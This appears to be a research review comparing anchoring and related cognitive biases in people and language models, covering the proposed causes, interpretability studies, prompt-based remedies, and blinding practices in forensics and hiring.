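An AI agent and a person may accept a default for different reasons. Anchoring is the best effect for comparing causes, because psychologists have proposed several detailed explanations for it and tested them against each other. All of these explanations are still disputed, so it is hard to say what a model would need to have in common with people for its anchoring to have the same causes.

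### Four explanations of anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move toward a sensible answer and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version as a loop, in which a person checks whether a number is plausible, changes it if it isn't, and checks again. If you think a river could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200 km long, you would stop near 800 when starting from 300 and near 1,200 when starting from 3,000.

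If this is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 898 people and found no effect of time pressure. In the largest, people with a seven-second limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, versus 9.9 seconds for those without one, but anchoring was about equally strong. Hurried people may adjust faster instead of stopping earlier, though. The experimenters also supplied all the anchors, and time pressure did reduce adjustment in some older experiments where people supplied their own, such as using the boiling point of water at sea level to estimate its boiling point on Mount Everest.

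Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility instead. On this account, people deciding whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles think of facts that suggest a long river, and these facts still come to mind easily when they estimate its length. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, failed in four experiments to reproduce a result that they considered the signature of this process. A fifth experiment with a different method also found no sign of it.

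According to Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use the scale, not what they believe about the object. To someone who has just thought about 10 kg, 400 kg sounds enormous, so they might say a large animal weighs 300 kg instead, even though they picture it as the same size. If the theory is right, considering other numbers on the same scale should dilute the effect. But in the experiments reported in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions on the same scale, and the last number people had considered made little difference.

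Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, return to the adjustment explanation but argue that stopping early can be sensible, because thinking takes time. In a simplified example, someone starts 40 units from the right answer, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. The first four steps remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 units. If the time each step takes is as bad as 4 units of error, it is best to stop after three steps, 5 units from the right answer. If it is as bad as 8 units, it is best to stop after two steps, 10 units away.

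Their full model accounts for ten findings, including that rewards for accuracy help more when people choose their own starting point. It also predicts more anchoring when people have more reason to answer quickly, so the results of Röseler and colleagues are evidence against it too. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) says that psychologists still do not fully understand why anchoring occurs. The newer experiments have mostly ruled explanations out.

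### Five explanations for models

These theories are hard to apply to models. A model that answers immediately puts every question through the same number of layers, so it can't stop adjusting early. Letting it write out its reasoning is the closest equivalent to giving it more time, but this did not reliably reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiments.

Other explanations are more specific to models, and each makes a different prediction:

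| Possible cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Imitating text by people who were themselves anchored | The effect comes from pretraining and varies with the same conditions as in people |
| Copying a number from the context | Many answers equal the anchor exactly, whatever its source |
| Treating the number as evidence | Reliable sources move the answer further, and random numbers don't move it |
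| Doing what the prompt seems to want | Wording that sounds like a request has the largest effect |
| Recognising a famous experiment | Textbook questions produce different results from new ones |

In Bose's result, the model ignored anchors on textbook-style questions and adopted them for invented quantities, so recognition can't explain much of the effect. A number from a slot machine is not evidence about the quantity being estimated, so the use of evidence alone can't explain why such a number shifts estimates.

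Some evidence suggests that models learn these biases by imitating human text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces the source of cognitive biases in models by finetuning each model on the instructions originally used for another model with different biases. The resulting biases depended mostly on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than on the instructions. Random variation in training had a small effect. But models also learn to copy and to use context during pretraining, so the result doesn't show that they picked up the biases from human examples.

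### Numbers printed on photographs

Copying is easiest to see in *Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026). Shalankin printed "Rate this image as 8/10", or the same sentence with another even number from 0 to 10, on 700 street photographs. Six small models that accept images then rated each picture's visual appeal from 0 to 10. The printed number explained 18% to 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

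Qwen3-VL-8B was at the top of that range. When it answered without reasoning, it gave exactly the printed score for every photograph marked 2, 4, 6 or 8. Insufficient adjustment is a poor description of this, because the model did not adjust at all. It may have copied the number or obeyed the sentence, which is an instruction.

Three of the models were also tested with other wordings. "Score: 8/10" generally had the strongest effect, and "Another person rated this 8/10" the weakest. "Score: 8/10" isn't an instruction, so its effect is evidence against the idea that the models were simply obeying. However, the prompt required a field called "score", so the text looked like an answer already filled in. A bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, so that model doesn't simply copy any number in its input.

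Shalankin also trained a simple classifier on the values at each layer of five of the models to identify the printed number. The classifier became almost perfect at a layer between the 12th and the 34th, depending on the model. In four models, a later layer was best for predicting the score the model gave to the unmarked picture. In Gemma-3 the two layers were the same, although Shalankin describes them as separate in all five models.

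The classifier shows that a layer contains the number, but not that the model uses it there. To test that, Shalankin would have to change the layer's values and see whether the rating changed. The study also had no human ratings, so the layers that best predict "quality" are only the best at predicting the model's own ratings.

### Following the anchor through a network

In their June 2026 study of the slot-machine effect, Owusu and colleagues changed values inside the model to find out which connections carried it.

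They first turned each estimation question into a multiple-choice question. A written number can take several tokens, whereas an option's letter takes one, so the model produces a single score, called a logit, for each option. They shuffled the options because models often favour particular letters or positions. They then subtracted the anchor's logit from the correct answer's:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor}), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{slot machine}} - m_{\text{Xs}}$$

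Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the anchor 20% when a string of Xs replaces the slot machine's number. The difference $m$ is the natural logarithm of 60/20, or 1.10. If showing the number changes the probabilities to 50% and 25%, $m$ falls to 0.69 and $\Delta m$ is −0.41. The average $\Delta m$ was negative in all four models for both high and low anchors.

Next, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to this change and ranked the parts. They did this once for nodes (components such as attention heads) and once for edges (the connections between nodes). To check each ranking, they ran the prompt with Xs, kept the values of the highest-ranked parts, and replaced everything else with values from the slot-machine run. If the ranking is right, those few parts should be enough to make the model answer as if it had never seen the number.

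The best method scored 0.92 to 0.97 for edges and 0.60 to 0.71 for nodes, on a scale where 1 means that even very small sets of parts recover the whole difference. Random edges scored about 0.25 to 0.33. Edges are finer units than nodes, so they should have some advantage. Still, the result suggests that anchoring depends more on particular routes through the network than on a few biased components.

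Edges chosen for high anchors also worked for low anchors, and vice versa, with scores of 0.93 to 0.98. Edges transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model when Owusu and colleagues kept only the top 5%. For low anchors in base Qwen, the model's own edges recovered 92% of the difference, while those from the instruction-tuned version recovered 29%. But these small sets gave erratic results. In instruction-tuned Llama, edges chosen for high anchors recovered 81% of the low-anchor difference, while edges chosen for low anchors recovered only 41%.

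The multiple-choice format may encourage anchoring, because the slot machine's number is always one of the options and the model can match it. The effect also depends on the number of options. Instruction-tuned Qwen moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options but on 2% with two, where on average it moved away from the anchors.

Even a perfect map of these connections wouldn't show why the model uses the number, because a model that weighed evidence sensibly would also need connections that carry numbers from a document to its answer. A good next experiment would map the connections twice, once for a number from a slot machine and once for the same number from a reliable source. If the two maps matched, anchoring would look like a side effect of how the model ordinarily reads documents.

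### An average that can hide the effect

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the anchor's contribution from the models' outputs alone. It tested six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and recorded the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% to questions like the one about African countries. The main results leave out the original question because the models might have seen it in training. With the original anchors of 10 and 65, the typical model's estimates differed by 7.17 points, an index of about 0.13, compared with 20 points in the 1974 experiment.

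The prompt consisted of an opening scene, a comparison, a request for an estimate and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo ran all 16 combinations of these four parts and calculated how much, on average, adding the anchor changed the log-probability of each answer. In several models, this contribution didn't match how the estimates changed. For example, GPT-Neo's estimates usually rose with the higher anchor, but the anchor's measured contribution fell.

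This mismatch can arise because the measure averages over all 101 answers. Suppose the number 65 doubles the probability of every answer above 50% and halves the probability of every answer below it. The estimate rises, but the increases and decreases in log-probability cancel, so the average contribution is zero. The measure therefore provides little evidence about what raises or lowers an estimate, and Valencia-Clavijo doesn't claim that it reveals the mechanism.

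### 2,430 versions of one experiment

If a model and a group of people both have an index of 0.4, it is tempting to conclude that they work alike. Michelle Vaccaro's demonstration in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how easy such a match is to find. It combined:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families;
- three system prompts (a humanlike persona, an incentive or nothing);
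- three distances between the anchor and the answer;
- three ways of presenting the anchor (in a comparison, embedded in the text or incidentally);
- five questions;
- two rules for outliers.

These choices make 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions, and a researcher could defend any of them. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families and report "consistent" humanlike anchoring, or pick other versions and report none.

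The full range exaggerates the problem somewhat. Each version uses a single question, so extreme values are likely, and some of the choices should affect the result, such as whether the prompt asks for a comparison. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. Still, the range means that similar averages are poor evidence of similar causes. Stronger evidence would be an index that rose and fell under the same conditions in models and people, if researchers had fixed those conditions before the experiment.

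### Is anchoring mathematically unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that models and people share a constraint, not a mechanism. Both process information in sequence, and Wu and colleagues claim to prove that this makes anchoring inevitable in language models. They make three assumptions:

1. The model gives some attention to earlier tokens.
2. Each token's computation can use only the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking.
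3. The output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

From these assumptions they conclude that changing the order of the input must sometimes change the output. This is true, but it nearly restates the third assumption. It also doesn't imply that earlier information always has more influence.

The anchoring theorem makes a stronger claim, that the answer must carry information about the anchor. The model gives some attention to the anchor when it processes the question, so the anchor changes the model's internal values. Wu and colleagues use a linear approximation to extend this result to the answer. But later layers can cancel the change or make no use of it. Even if some influence remains, it could alter a probability by one part in a million or push the estimate away from the anchor, and neither would be anchoring in the usual sense.

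Wu and colleagues' numerical estimate can't be right for a standard experiment either. They roughly estimate that a typical model's answer carries at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit). But in an experiment with two equally likely anchors, an answer can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about which one the model saw. Jhang's results show that the anchor's effect can be close to zero in practice.

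A third theorem concerns the number of runs needed to remove order effects. Averaging over every order of $n$ items takes $n!$ runs, which is 120 for five documents and more than 3.6 million for ten. Wu and colleagues show that a random sample of orders gives a good approximation, so the number of runs is an obstacle only to removing order effects completely by averaging.

They also tested 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with the anchor in each of eight positions in a short text. An exponential curve fit the effect of position better than a straight line or a power law. This supports their assumption about how attention declines. It doesn't support the claim that anchoring is unavoidable, because finding a bias in 12 models can't show that every model must have it.

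In one of two experiments with people, 289 participants saw the anchor either before or after background information. Those who saw it first gave estimates closer to it. Wu and colleagues report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 they had predicted from the models. However, their formula gives only about 0.05 before they multiply it by a constant from earlier research on human anchoring, so the size of the prediction comes mostly from human data. The averages and standard deviations they report also imply a difference of about 0.79, outside the predicted range.

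In the other experiment, the anchor's position mattered more when people had to remember six digits instead of two, and it mattered most for people with the lowest memory capacity. This suggests that the effect comes from a limit on human working memory of about four items. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't have this limit, and they write that the similar biases are "not due to shared mechanisms".

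### Experiments that could tell the causes apart

People and models are most alike in that both shift their judgments less when they are confident. Almost every explanation predicts this, so it doesn't show that they share a cause. Even insufficient adjustment predicts it, because a confident person has a narrower range of plausible answers to stop at. Repetition could also affect people and models for different reasons. Fluency may make a familiar statement seem truer to people, while a model could produce the same ratings because it assigns repeated text a higher probability, without anything like a feeling of ease.

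Experiments are more useful when the explanations predict different results. One experiment could state the anchor in feet and ask for the answer in metres. If the model treats "500 feet" as evidence, its answer should move toward 152, but if it copies the number, its answer should move toward 500. Another experiment could put twelve unrelated numbers on the same scale between the anchor and the question. People's estimates still followed the original anchor in this case, but a model that copies the most recent number would follow the twelfth.

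A developer can measure how far a supplier's price moves an agent's valuation without knowing the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Extra thinking time should help a person who stops adjusting away from the anchor too early, but it may do nothing for a model that wrongly treats the anchor as the expected answer.

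## Do warnings, second thoughts and considering the opposite work on models?

Psychologists have tried to reduce anchoring and framing by asking people, for example, to watch out for the bias or argue against their first answer. The same requests can be put in a prompt. Some help models, but mostly on tasks where the model can identify what would make an answer better.

| Result on models | Remedies |
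|---|---|
| Helped | Looking for counterexamples, in reasoning models playing a rule-finding game; considering the opposite wording, on questions about stereotypes; reading one prediction on each side of the model's own answer; setting aside an outcome stated in the prompt |
| Failed, or made no reliable difference | Warnings about anchoring or framing; instructions to ignore an expert's prediction; reflecting on an anchored estimate; pretending not to know past events |
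| Hardly tested | Incentives; arguing against an anchor; asking "could you be wrong?" and counting the right answers lost |

Nearly all of these tests used prompts of a few sentences. None used an agent working from long retrieved documents.

### Warnings and incentives

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) warned people that a number they had seen could affect their estimates, or offered them a prize for accuracy, but neither got rid of anchoring. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that warnings and payment did reduce anchoring when people had come up with the starting number themselves, as when they estimated the boiling point of water on Mount Everest.

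Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) attributed the difference to whether people know which way to adjust. Someone who starts at 100°C to estimate the boiling point of water on Everest knows to go lower, so extra effort lowers the estimate. Someone who has just considered 2,000 miles as the length of the Mississippi may not know whether the river is longer or shorter, so extra effort could move the estimate either way, including back toward the anchor. When participants knew the direction, payment moved their estimates further from the anchor, even when the experimenters had supplied that anchor.

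If models are similar to people, telling an agent that sellers usually ask too much should work better than telling it to beware of anchoring. The best-documented warning tells models to beware of the bias. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026) describes *Cognitive Mirrors*, an October 2026 study by Zaynab Shahid of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B). Shahid asked the same questions with and without a preamble that named the bias, defined it and told the model to resist it.

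Without the warning, estimates after a high anchor were on average 1.9 times as large as those after a low one. With the warning, they were 1.6 times as large, but this reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Gain wording raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and by 54 with it.

The anchoring result is inconclusive. High-anchor estimates went from 90% above the low-anchor ones to 60% above, which would be a useful improvement if it were real, but there were only ten scenarios. The framing result is clearer because the gap didn't shrink at all. The CFA Institute's tests agree, since defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it.

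A warning can't help much if a model has no other information to base its answer on, as with Bose's invented quantities, where naming the experiment made little difference.

Kraishan had slightly more success by asking models to restate the anchor before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five managerial scenarios, although it increased anchoring in DeepSeek-V3. A remedy with no effect would shift all five scenarios in the same direction one time in 16, so the result isn't statistically significant. A real effect would also be surprising, because Wilson and colleagues found that a number affects people only if they pay attention to it, and restating the number should increase that attention.

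Payment has no obvious equivalent for a model. A prompt can include the promise of a reward, and one of Vaccaro's system prompts described an incentive, but that exercise didn't test whether incentives help.

### Arguing against the number

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people with strong views on capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to prevent this. It worked better to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

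Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to anchoring. They showed car experts a used car, mentioned a high or low price for it, and asked them to estimate its value. The price influenced their estimates considerably less when the experimenter first asked them for arguments against it. The selective accessibility theory predicts this, but given that theory's failed replications, the remedy may work for another reason.

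Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried several remedies on questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things such as stock prices and the weather. One question asks for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 pm and mentions that it was 68°F a week earlier. Some prompts added one person's prediction of 60°F, and others added another person's prediction of 76°F. The models answered each version 30 times.

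Lou and Sun tested four remedies on the 12 questions that came with predictions like these, because the predictions had especially strong effects. The table shows the average anchoring index, with the two predictions as anchors.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
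| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the four helped meaningfully, and GPT-4o's average was higher with each, though only slightly with reflection. The instruction to ignore the prediction also called it "an answer from a PTF expert", which may have given it more authority. A model that follows an expert's forecast after the user has told it not to is failing to follow instructions, even when following the forecast isn't a mistake. Huang and colleagues tested careful thinking and second attempts on two smaller models, with similarly discouraging results.

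Lou and Sun then gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, its answer was almost exactly the same as with no prediction. On one of these, it answered 68 with no prediction, about 61 or 76 with a single prediction, and 68.5 with both. On the other four questions, each prediction alone had raised the answer, and the answer with both fell between those two.

This looks more like averaging than resistance to anchoring. The method restores the original answer when one prediction is too high and the other is too low by a similar amount. But an agent comparing two sellers' asking prices will often see two numbers that are both too high.

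It also only partly resembles considering the opposite. The car experts had to use their own knowledge to find reasons against a price, whereas GPT-4 received a second number and no reasons. The model's original answer also isn't necessarily the right one to return to. If two informed forecasters both expect a warmer Sunday than the model does, the model should probably raise its estimate.

### Looking for counterexamples

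An agent can also mislead itself by how it chooses what evidence to look for. In a 1960 experiment, Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8-10-12 will hear "yes" and learn little. Proposing 3-7-20 would show that the guess is too narrow.

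Only six people announced the right rule on their first try. They had proposed about 1.8 triples that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, played similar games with 11 model set-ups, six with reasoning and five without. Each game allowed up to 45 guesses. They also tested two remedies that psychologists had developed for people:

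- **Think in opposites.** The model picks a property of its last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property.
- **Two goals.** The model looks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The feedback names the group a triple belongs to instead of saying "yes" or "no", so a triple that breaks the original rule no longer looks like a failure.

| Set-ups | No remedy | Think in opposites | Two goals |
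|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The percentages are the average share of games in which the model found the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues report an improvement from 42% to 56%, but this applies only to the set-ups with reasoning. The set-ups without reasoning did worse with two goals, perhaps because it is hard to keep track of two rules without writing anything down.

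Reasoning alone didn't make the models more critical of their guesses. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found more of the rules (41% compared with 33%), but it proposed only one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted, compared with one for every two with reasoning off. The models seem to need an instruction to look for counterexamples, and reasoning then helps them use what they find. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to look for counterexamples without the instruction, and the benefit carried over to a different puzzle and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

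This is the most encouraging evidence for considering the opposite, but the game is much easier to learn from than the web because every test returns a true answer. An agent that searches the web for evidence against a product may find a competitor's advertisement and have to decide how much to trust it.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes a simpler prompt. After the model answers, the user asks "Could you be wrong?" The idea comes from research on people. Hills describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which participants considered how their first estimate might be wrong and then made another. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy roughly ten times as much as combining the first with an ordinary second guess.

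Hills demonstrates the prompt on ChatGPT-4o with three examples:

- The model had assigned words such as "home" and "children" to Sara and "office" and "salary" to John. After the question, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- It had chosen an answer to a medical question about a disease of an organ that doesn't exist. It then pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional.
- It had explained why too much choice makes people less satisfied, without mentioning that a meta-analysis of 50 experiments found an average effect of almost zero. It then brought up the controversy.

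Hills ran each example more than ten times and got similar results, with comparable results from three other models. The responses contain useful information that the first answers left out. But all three first answers were flawed, so the examples can't show how the prompt affects a good answer. "Yes" is also nearly always a truthful reply to "Could you be wrong?", and a model could give it without noticing a particular mistake.

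Challenging a model's answers could make it abandon many correct ones. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and a challenge leads it to fix five of its 15 mistakes. If the challenge also makes it abandon more than five (about 6%) of its 85 correct answers, it becomes less accurate overall. A test therefore has to count both the mistakes fixed and the correct answers lost.

The existing evidence suggests that the risk of a model giving up its answer when challenged depends on how sure it is. Everything-PR reports that no model in Shahid's study dropped a correct answer when a user contradicted it, but the questions were about well-known facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always gave up its price for the T-shirt when a user questioned it and relayed another plausible price. Unfortunately, uncertain estimates like this one are also where a second look would help most.

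### Considering the opposite wording

The natural version of this remedy for framing is to think through the other description before choosing. Almashat and colleagues (2008) found that the framing effect disappeared when people listed the advantages and disadvantages of hypothetical medical treatments before choosing one.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, automated something similar for questions about social groups. A model might reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men, although the two express much the same stereotype. DeFrame has the model take these steps:

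1. Answer the question.
2. Rewrite it with the opposite wording.
3. Use both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
4. Revise the first answer using the guideline.

Lim and colleagues calculated the difference in how biased a model's answers were under positive and negative wording. They tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average and overall bias by 93%.

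These reductions are large partly because the correct answer to every question is "unknown", as it is for the question about which latecomer was the secretary. A model that became cautious and always answered "unknown" would score perfectly whether or not it had understood the effect of wording. Someone deciding between two treatments has no equally safe answer.

The results were weaker on requests where the model wrote its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful replies fell from 4.7% to 1.7%, and the difference between wordings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Adding the steps one at a time showed that revising the answer accounted for most of the drop in harmful replies. But on the BBQ questions about gender, revision alone widened the difference between wordings from 3.9 points to 5.1. Adding the guideline and the opposite wording reduced it to 2.5.

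Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, also found that guided revision works well against stereotypes. They adapted five practices that psychologists teach people to reduce prejudice, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype or taking the point of view of the person concerned. The model gives an answer, then applies the three steps of one practice to it. On each of the three models they tested, the two best methods of all those compared used this kind of revision. It did not worsen performance on reasoning tests.

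All five practices worked about equally well on Llama-3.1-8B, so which one is used may matter less than having the model check its answer for stereotypes at all.

Revision may have worked for stereotypes, when reflection did not help with Lou and Sun's predictions, because a model that finds a stereotype in its answer can identify what to change. Simmons and colleagues similarly explained people's corrections by whether they could tell what to change. If a model has predicted 76°F after reading a forecast of 76°F, it has no sign that the figure is too high, and the forecast is still in its context when it looks again.

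Gain and loss wording falls between these cases. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore the phrasing, and it reduced changes in advice by about a third. The model could calculate the missing probability exactly, but it still had to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

### Setting aside what one knows

Sometimes the remedy is to answer as if one had never seen the information, which people find hard. In studies of hindsight bias, beginning with Fischhoff (1975), people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand.

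Researchers face the same problem when they test models as forecasters, because a model may already know how past events ended. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They asked 201 questions about events that happened before any model's training data ended, and 276 about events that happened after every model's training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both sets about equally well.

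The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, probably because elections and wars appear so often in the training data.

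Li and colleagues tested whether the later events were simply harder to predict, using questions about the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), even though GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that happened after both models' training data ended.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. The reasoning models almost never mentioned anything from after the cutoff, yet their remaining gap was larger than the other models' (0.086 compared with 0.064). Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) also found that models told to respect a historical cutoff still recalled economic and financial figures from after it.

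These results concern facts that a model learned in training, whereas a retrieved document is in the context, where the model can at least identify what it is supposed to ignore. Jhang tested this more directly by giving models a short everyday situation and telling them what happened next, then asked them to put the outcome aside and say how likely it had seemed from the situation alone.

After reading the outcome, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave it a lower probability, on average, than when they had not read it. This is the opposite of human hindsight bias. The instruction lowered Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini with high reasoning by 0.9 points.

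So recent models can avoid being pulled toward a sentence they have just read, though they may overcorrect. Jhang's models were also newer than Li and colleagues', so the location of the information may not fully explain the better result. One clearly marked sentence is also much easier to set aside than a price that has influenced an agent's last five searches. Christian and Mazor (2026), whose work Jhang cites, compare such instructions with withholding the information from the model.

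### Testing these remedies on documents

The most useful missing experiment would adapt the car study. An agent would retrieve a page with a high or low price for a used car and be prompted to list reasons that price might be wrong before giving its own valuation. Another group of runs would include a warning about the direction of the error, such as "sellers usually ask too much". A third would include only a general warning about anchoring.

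The experiment should also vary the source of the price. A remedy that makes an agent distrust every number will appear to work well when the number is random, but it will make the agent worse at using a reliable valuation. Comparing sources, as Jhang did for anchors, would reveal this. A good remedy should reduce the influence of a random price while preserving most of the influence of an independent appraiser's valuation.

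The position of the warning may matter too. In the tests so far, the warning and the number were usually a few lines apart. An agent might read a warning at the start of a task and see the number 50,000 tokens later, or read the warning only after it has written the number into its notes.

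## Does it work better to change what the model sees or how its answers are combined?

A warning about a number leaves the number in the model's context. A developer can instead remove the number, hold it back until the model has answered, surround it with other documents, or collect several answers and combine them. Only removal is certain to stop the number from influencing the answer. Crime laboratories and employers have also tried removing biasing information, but this has not always improved their decisions.

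### What forensic examiners are better off not knowing

In 2006, Dror and Charlton asked fingerprint examiners to re-examine prints they had judged in past cases. When the experimenters suggested that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, according to Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). That was four of 24 judgments. The Open University's *CSI* criticises research on this kind of bias for using small samples, lacking control groups and not measuring accuracy.

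Stewart and Kukucka describe another experiment, which is closer to what a search agent does. Software that searches a fingerprint database returns a ranked list of similar prints, and researchers shuffled the list before examiners saw it. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. Some examiners now recommend hiding the software's scores and shuffling every list.

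Stewart and Kukucka's own results are mixed. They asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with three faces that recognition software had supposedly found, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. People rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.2 on a seven-point scale, versus 3.2 for the lowest), but were no more likely to pick it as the culprit. In a second task, people most often picked the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, although the effect on similarity ratings was not statistically significant. Only 21 participants passed the attention check the researchers had planned to use, so carelessness may have hidden some effects.

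Examiners don't need to know about a confession to compare two fingerprints. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calls a detail task-relevant only if it affects how similar the prints should look if they come from the same finger, or if they come from different fingers. The curve of a surface is relevant because it can distort a print. A confession is not, because it makes guilt more likely without affecting how the prints look. *Biased and Biasing* reports that more than 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

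Some commentators reply that a confession can still help an examiner reach the right answer. Thompson accepts that it might, but objects that a jury will then treat the confession and the fingerprint match as independent evidence, and so count the confession twice. In his model, which he fitted to data from real examiners, a declared match is about 500 times as likely when the prints have the same source as when they don't. If a confession leads the examiner to lower the similarity required for a match by a quarter of a standard deviation, the ratio drops to about 250. If the examiner lowers it by a full standard deviation, the ratio drops to about 39.

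The same thing can happen when one agent delegates to others. Suppose a subagent rates a supplier's quality after reading its price, and the main agent then compares suppliers on quality and price. If a high price raised the quality rating, the main agent counts the price twice. Hiding the price from the subagent can therefore improve the final choice even if it makes the quality rating slightly less accurate.

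Laboratories can also add information instead of removing it, for example by mixing prints known not to match into the comparison. According to *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, the extra prints made a declared match more trustworthy but mock examiners more overconfident. When the suspect's print didn't match, the share of correct "no match" judgments fell from 64.3% to 26.7%.

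### Hidden names in hiring

The best-known example of blinding comes from orchestras, many of which began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (1997), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. Goldin and Rouse themselves mention large standard errors and one persistent effect in the opposite direction. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that their estimated effects on hiring, about 5 percentage points in completely blind auditions and 1 point across all rounds, were not statistically significant. The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) defends the finding partly because blind auditions are real, unlike the artificial set-ups in many failed psychology experiments.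 That makes the question more important, but the estimates are still imprecise.

Two randomised trials found that hiding names hurt the people it was meant to help. In *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues asked more than 2,100 Australian public servants to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates. Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV without a name, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist it with a man's name. Hiding names would therefore have reduced the number of women on the shortlist. However, the reviewers knew that no real job was at stake and may have behaved better than they would in real hiring.

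In France, the public employment service sent employers either ordinary or anonymous CVs for real vacancies. J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France* reports that anonymity widened the gap in interview rates between minority candidates and others by 10.7 percentage points, from 2.4 to about 13. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations. The firms that chose to take part were already relatively favourable to minority candidates. Employers who could see the names also seem to have made allowances for career gaps and other weak points that might reflect discrimination elsewhere.

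Blinding removes the whole effect of a detail, including any part that was helping, but it doesn't necessarily make selection worse. *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (CEPR, 2025) found that blind review scores for academic papers predicted later citations and publication as accurately as scores from reviewers who could see the authors' names.

### 520 decisions with and without race and gender

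*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether models can ignore a person's race and gender when told to, by comparing the decisions they make with and without this information.

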